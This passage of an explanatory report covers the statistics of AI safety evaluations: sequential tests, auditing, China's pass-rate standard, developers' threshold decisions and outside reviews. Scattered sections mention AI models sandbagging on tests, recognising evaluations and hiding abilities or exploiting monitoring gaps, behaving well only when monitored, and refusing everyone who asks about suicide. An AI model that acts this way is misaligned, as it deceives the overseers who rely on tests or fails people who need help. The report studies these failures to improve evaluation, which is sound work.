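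Cer-Eval needed 30% to 40% fewer questions to evaluate GPT-4o on MMLU and on a set of mathematics problems, and 10% fewer on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's writing with another model's. Those reductions required accepting a margin 1.5 times as wide as the full dataset would give. At the full dataset's margin, Cer-Eval needed 5% to 10% fewer questions on MMLU and the mathematics problems. Every interval in the trials contained the true score, which suggests that the margins are cautious. However, each setting was repeated only 20 times, so the proof is better evidence of validity than the trials.

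Wang and colleagues also tested more than 200 models on AlpacaEval and found that larger models seemed to need more questions. This was because their scores were closer to 50%, where results vary most. Models with very high scores need fewer questions for a given margin, which helps safety testing, but a high threshold also requires a smaller margin.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use older models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative about a new model. If the predictions are wrong, their confidence sequences remain valid but shrink more slowly. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more elaborate selection rules.

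Auditors who search for failures aren't trying to estimate the average pass rate, since a sample of deliberately difficult prompts is weak evidence of it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show what such a search can establish. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of use, 5% in their experiments, and on which the system scores below a threshold. They run two e-processes side by side. The first tests the hypothesis that the system has no failure mode, and the auditor rejects the system if this e-process reaches 20. The second tests the hypothesis that the auditor's search will home in on a failure mode within a budget of m cases, and the system passes the audit if this e-process reaches 20. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error allowance.

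The second test can't start until the budget is used up. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test can pass a sound system more often than the test's error rate, because the search might still find something later.

One experiment simulated a system's answers to 448 graduate-level science questions, with accuracy below the 85% threshold in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it in 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who learned from earlier answers needed more questions, but found the weakness far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, above the 83% threshold, so a test of average agreement would favour it. Agreement in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and the learning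 auditor concentrated on the weak ones without being told the categories.

The auditors with fixed plans often passed flawed systems. This was correct under the definitions, since the systems did survive those particular audits. A pass shows that a system is sound everywhere only if the auditor's search would eventually find any existing failure mode, and that guarantee holds only as the budget grows without limit. The method can therefore quickly prove that a system fails somewhere, but the reliability of a certificate depends on the auditor.

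### What early stopping costs

Sequential tests save responses on average, but an individual test can run much longer than a fixed one. For a 97% model, Wald's test has a 22% chance of still being undecided after 151 responses, about the length of the fixed plan, and a 6% chance after 271. A developer with a limited supply of expert-written prompts can set a maximum and refuse certification if the test reaches it without a decision. This can't increase false certification, but it rejects more good models.

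The model and the scoring rule have to stay the same throughout. If the developer retrains the model partway through, the product has to restart at 1. To divide the 5% error allowance among five versions, the developer can require each version's product to reach 100 instead of 20, which lengthens a perfect run from 73 responses to 112. The prompts also need to be in random order, because if the easy ones come first, the developer could certify the model before testing it on a hard one.

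Finally, the pass rate at the moment of stopping is a biased estimate of the true rate, because the test stops as soon as the results are good enough to certify the model, even if they are good by chance. Among models with a true pass rate of 97% that pass Wald's test, the average observed pass rate is 99.1%. Models that the test stops early for poor results tend to look worse than they are. A developer who wants to publish a pass rate should give the interval from a confidence sequence, or draw a separate fixed-size sample after the test ends.

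## Pass-rate rules that developers and regulators publish

A Chinese national standard requires companies that offer generative AI services to the public to ensure that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs are free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting separatism to invading privacy. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead based some of their most serious safety decisions on written arguments with no fixed pass rate.

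### 900 safe answers out of 1,000

Under the Chinese standard, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. An assessor draws at least 1,000 of them at random and checks the model's answers by hand, then runs a second check of at least 1,000 questions with keyword lists or classifiers. The model passes if the observed pass rate is at least 90% in both checks, without using a confidence bound.

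A model with 900 safe answers out of 1,000 therefore passes, although the exact 95% lower bound on its true pass rate is 88.3%. A model whose true rate is exactly 90% reaches 900 about 53% of the time. If the two checks used independent samples and had no scoring errors, this model would pass both 28% of the time, far more often than the 5% that a test at 95% confidence allows.

The standard has similar rules for refusals and for training data. The provider keeps one bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should answer, and the assessor draws at least 300 from each. For each type of training data, such as text or images, the assessor checks at least 4,000 items by hand.

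| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result | 95% bound for a result exactly at the bar | Chance of passing if the true rate is at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs | 1,000 | at least 90% | at least 88.3% | 53% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% | at least 92.4% | 57% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 | at most 5% | at most 7.6% | 57% |
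| Acceptable training data | 4,000 | at least 96% | at least 95.5% | 52% |

Every rule in the table compares the observed rate with the bar, so a model whose true rate is exactly at the bar passes slightly more than half the time. The large samples do make it unlikely that a model well below the bar will pass. On a 1,000-question check, a model at 89% passes 17% of the time and one at 88% about 3%, but the six-of-ten counting rule certifies a model five points below its bar 15% of the time.

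The output check would need only a small change to become a valid test. With 1,000 questions, the assessor would require 916 safe answers instead of 900, and a model with a true pass rate of 93% would still pass 96% of the time. The refusal test needs a bigger change, because a valid test with 300 questions and a 95% bar allows eight failures, while the standard allows 15.

The training-data rule shows why it helps to set the required pass rate above the real target. Providers may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", but the filtered data must score at least 96% in the manual check. A score of exactly 96% would show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the data is acceptable.

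### What the 90% describes

The pass rate applies to the provider's question bank, which concentrates on risky subjects. Most users ask about other things, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that one in ten answers to ordinary users is unsafe. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct, unprocessed output, so a service that filters its answers may do better than its test score. Users who try to get around the safeguards may do more damage than one would expect from the test results.

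If a provider claims only that the model can handle the provider's own question bank, and the model always answers a question the same way, the bank is a finite lot. A sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 leaves half the questions unchecked, so after 900 safe answers the lower bound on the share answered safely rises slightly, from 88.3% to 88.8%.

An overall pass rate of 90% can hide complete failure on several risks. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, which cover discrimination and violations of "socialist core values", and at least 20 on each of the other 14. With a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 50 questions on four of the 17 risks, or all 20 on ten of the other 14, and still pass 90% overall by answering everything else safely. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but the smallest categories have too few questions to support a demanding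 minimum. Even 20 safe answers out of 20 give a lower bound of only 86% on the true pass rate.

Tuning could also raise the score. One safety measure the standard suggests is to build a bank of questions that make the model produce risky outputs, use it to optimize the model, and test again. If the same questions appear in the official check, the result will overstate how well the model handles new ones. Providers must update the test bank at least once a month, but this helps only to the extent that new questions replace old ones.

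The output check uses pooled results, not a count of passing batches. The standard has a batch rule only for training data that people have labelled. A reviewer samples each batch and sends the batch back for relabelling if the sample contains mistakes, or discards the whole batch if the sample contains illegal or unhealthy content. Each batch is judged separately, so nine clean batches cannot make up for a bad tenth one. Similarly, a provider has to meet all of the output rules, so meeting some cannot make up for failing another.

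The standard supports the official registration of AI services, but its testing methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete intensely and release new models quickly.

### Conversations and repeated attempts

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends testing whole conversations as well as single prompts when measuring how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that Anthropic's own method fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation.

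A conversation graded this way is like a batch in which every response must be safe. If each response is safe 99% of the time and the responses are independent, the model passes about 95% of five-turn conversations but only 90% of ten-turn ones. A developer who reports the share of conversations that pass should therefore also report their length. Real conversations may get harder as they go on, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly.

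Grouping replies by conversation makes more sense than grouping them into arbitrary batches. If the fifth reply gives a user dangerous instructions, the user has them even if the first four replies were safe, so it is natural to make claims about the share of safe conversations. But each conversation counts as one trial, so showing that at least 95% of conversations are safe takes 59 safe conversations in a row, whether each has five turns or fifty.

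In tests for dangerous capabilities, developers can give a model several attempts at a task and count it as done if any attempt succeeds. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, prefers this method because real users can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, using one attempt per task. It then recalculated the score with multiple attempts and got about 0.72. Neither score is wrong, but they measure different things, and only the second would exceed a threshold of 0.5.

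The effort that testers put into prompting and tools can matter even more. Stein-Perlman describes cybersecurity tests that Meta used to rule out dangerous capabilities. Performance on those tests later rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to have dangerous capabilities, but the original results had not shown that. A larger sample would have measured the 5% more precisely without revealing that the model could do better.

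### Thresholds without a number

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version dates from February 2026, sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's detailed reading, describes the policy's central design principle as flexibility and a "strong argument". Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the threats, the evidence and its overall assessment. One report's chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons describes the threat, current capabilities and safeguards, then assesses the risk.

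In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the CB-2 threat threshold. It had asked expert teams to work through two scenarios with the model's help, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model. However, none of the teams' plans scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

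*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card by the same blogger, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, nobody can calculate the chance of a wrong verdict. Sixteen people are also too few to rule much out. If 13 of 16 say they needed the model, the true share among similar experts could be as high as 95%, and anyone claiming the capability is absent has to allow for that possibility. The participants are also only giving their own opinions of how much the model helped, and a feasibility score may be a better measure of the danger.

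OpenAI also didn't explain how it got from its o3 model's test scores to its conclusion about biological risk, or what results would have changed its mind. It said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats but had not reached that point. According to *New website analyzing AI companies model evals*, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or outperformed experts on the other three.

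Some checks in developers' reports do use random samples. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Another AI model examined a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*. If a perfect grader found no sandbagging in such a sample, the rate across all the transcripts would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the sample included transcripts from both the final model and partly trained versions. If a quarter came from the final model, the limit for that model would be 1.2%. If the grader missed half of the cases, either limit would roughly double.

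### Why developers use several kinds of evidence

Developers have a reasonable case for not relying on one pass rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company can't put a model in every situation it might meet, so it runs fixed tests for known problems, watches how models behave in training and real use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour. Fixed tests help compare model versions and catch problems that return, but each new model is better at recognizing artificial situations.

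A test can rank models correctly without accurately measuring their failure rates. OpenAI studied models that often engage in "metagaming", which here includes reasoning about what a test is meant to check. It found that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The scores could therefore help a developer choose between two models, but checking a 95% bar would require knowing how far the scores were off.

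Anthropic has raised the opposite worry, that tests could make a model look safer than it is. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. They might then hide their abilities or understand gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, but also plans to keep separate lines of argument that don't all depend on the tests.

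Separate lines of argument help most when they have different weaknesses. If a model behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being monitored, a fixed test and a monitored trial may both miss the problem. Passing both would be much weaker evidence than passing two independent tests. Developers who combine several kinds of evidence should explain how each could fail and whether the same cause could make the others fail.

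Precaution is another reason to act without a precise threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. The tests arguably fail to measure physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of laboratory work. Epoch AI still considers Anthropic largely justified in adopting its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, because the tests make the risk plausible.

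This precautionary reasoning justifies adding safeguards, because a developer doesn't need proof of danger to do that. But to claim that a model has not crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, a developer has to show that its tests would have revealed the capability.

### What outside reviewers dispute

Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have mostly questioned the arguments and the sensitivity of the tests, and a larger sample wouldn't necessarily fix either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but objected that the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating AI research before it could automate that research fully. A developer could measure progress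 towards full automation perfectly and still miss that danger.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the report about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect misbehaviour, which in statistics is called the power of a test. METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there were other cases like it.

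Redwood Research extends this criticism to "reliability claims", meaning claims that an assessment would probably have found any serious problem. Anthropic used such a claim to conclude, with only "moderate" confidence, that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. METR's first Frontier Risk Report relies on similar claims. Redwood Research argues that these claims are not strongly supported by capability tests or by auditing games, in which investigators look for a flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Kaur's calculations also show the need for evidence that a test can catch unsafe models, because a clean result means little if the test would probably miss one.

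Stein-Perlman complained more broadly in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. The results often seem strong, especially in biology and cybersecurity, and outsiders don't get enough information to check how hard the companies tried to bring out the models' abilities. METR's 2026 reviews are more favourable about Anthropic's evidence, but they cover later and longer reports.

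The reviewers' access limits how much their approval can add. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change their conclusions.

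Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The update also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. With this access, an evaluator could check details that determine whether a pass rate is valid, such as how many test runs the developer left out.

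### Reporting what the test measured

According to Ryan, Anthropic's November recommendations prioritize defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. Developers should also record how they set up each test so that others can reproduce it. In its guidance on mental-health evaluations, Anthropic gives more specific advice, such as reporting how often the grader agrees with experts and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. It also warns against using the developer interface to test risks that arise in a consumer chatbot.

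The definition of a pass matters as much as the error bars. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal score but fails people who need help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. The Chinese standard requires both, but its refusal tests count only whether the model answers, so a curt refusal scores the same as one that directs a person in crisis to a helpline.

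In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, CSET researcher Steph Batalis (2026) suggests reading an evaluation as scientists read an experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims their measurement supports. If 900 of 1,000 answers passed the Chinese test, for example, the assessor measured the pass rate on one provider's questions under one scoring method. NIST's distinction between a fixed benchmark and the broader population of questions serves the same purpose.

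*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes Risk-Based Evaluability Design, a method for recording the evidence behind a decision to deploy an AI system. The developer sets the highest tolerable failure rate before testing. The claim that the system stays within that rate is "supported" only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is at or below it. If the bound is higher, the claim is "unresolved", or "refuted" if the evidence shows a violation.

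Applied to the Chinese output check, with 95% confidence required for either a supported or a refuted claim, the rule gives three ranges:

| Safe answers out of 1,000 | Status of the claim that at least 90% are safe |
|---|---|
| 916 or more | supported |
| 884 to 915 | unresolved |
| 883 or fewer | refuted |

A score of 900 would pass under the standard but would be unresolved under R-BED. This unresolved middle range keeps the developer from treating a lack of proof as proof in either direction. The developer can resolve the claim by collecting more data if its test plan accounts for checking the results more than once. In the running example, the pooled result of 196 safe responses out of 200 supports the 95% claim because the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.5%, below the 5% that the claim allows.

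Srivastava's authorization rules prohibit full deployment while a claim linked to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. The developer may still allow restricted use if a tested safeguard outside the model prevents that harm from reaching people. For example, a customer-service agent that might approve excessive refunds could run behind a server that blocks refunds above a limit. The developer would then need evidence that the server blocks those refunds, in addition to evidence about the model.

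The method also records the test result, the assessment of the claim and the deployment decision separately. Each piece of evidence applies to a specific configuration, including the model, its instructions and its tools, and has a review date. A major model update can invalidate the evidence that depends on it, while a small change to an unrelated part may have no effect. The Chinese standard also calls for a new safety assessment after each important update. For severe harms, R-BED doesn't allow a developer to rely only on tests by the team that built or runs the system.

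Requiring a confidence bound would expose many tests that are too small, a problem that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in several widely cited results. Strict thresholds would also require much more testing, since supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 100 times as many failure-free trials as supporting a limit of 10%. Srivastava wants developers to base the limit on how much risk they can tolerate, even if they can't run enough trials to prove they meet it. If a developer instead sets the limit to suit its testing budget, its tests will support the claim, but the limit may be too high.

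Srivastava describes R-BED as a specification that nobody has yet shown to improve decisions. The bound assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate, so correlated prompts or an unrealistic test can still produce a false "supported" result. Fixing the threshold beforehand doesn't limit the number of attempts. A developer who tested five versions, all exactly at the 90% threshold, on a new sample of 1,000 questions each would have a 22% chance of getting at least one supported claim. Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.
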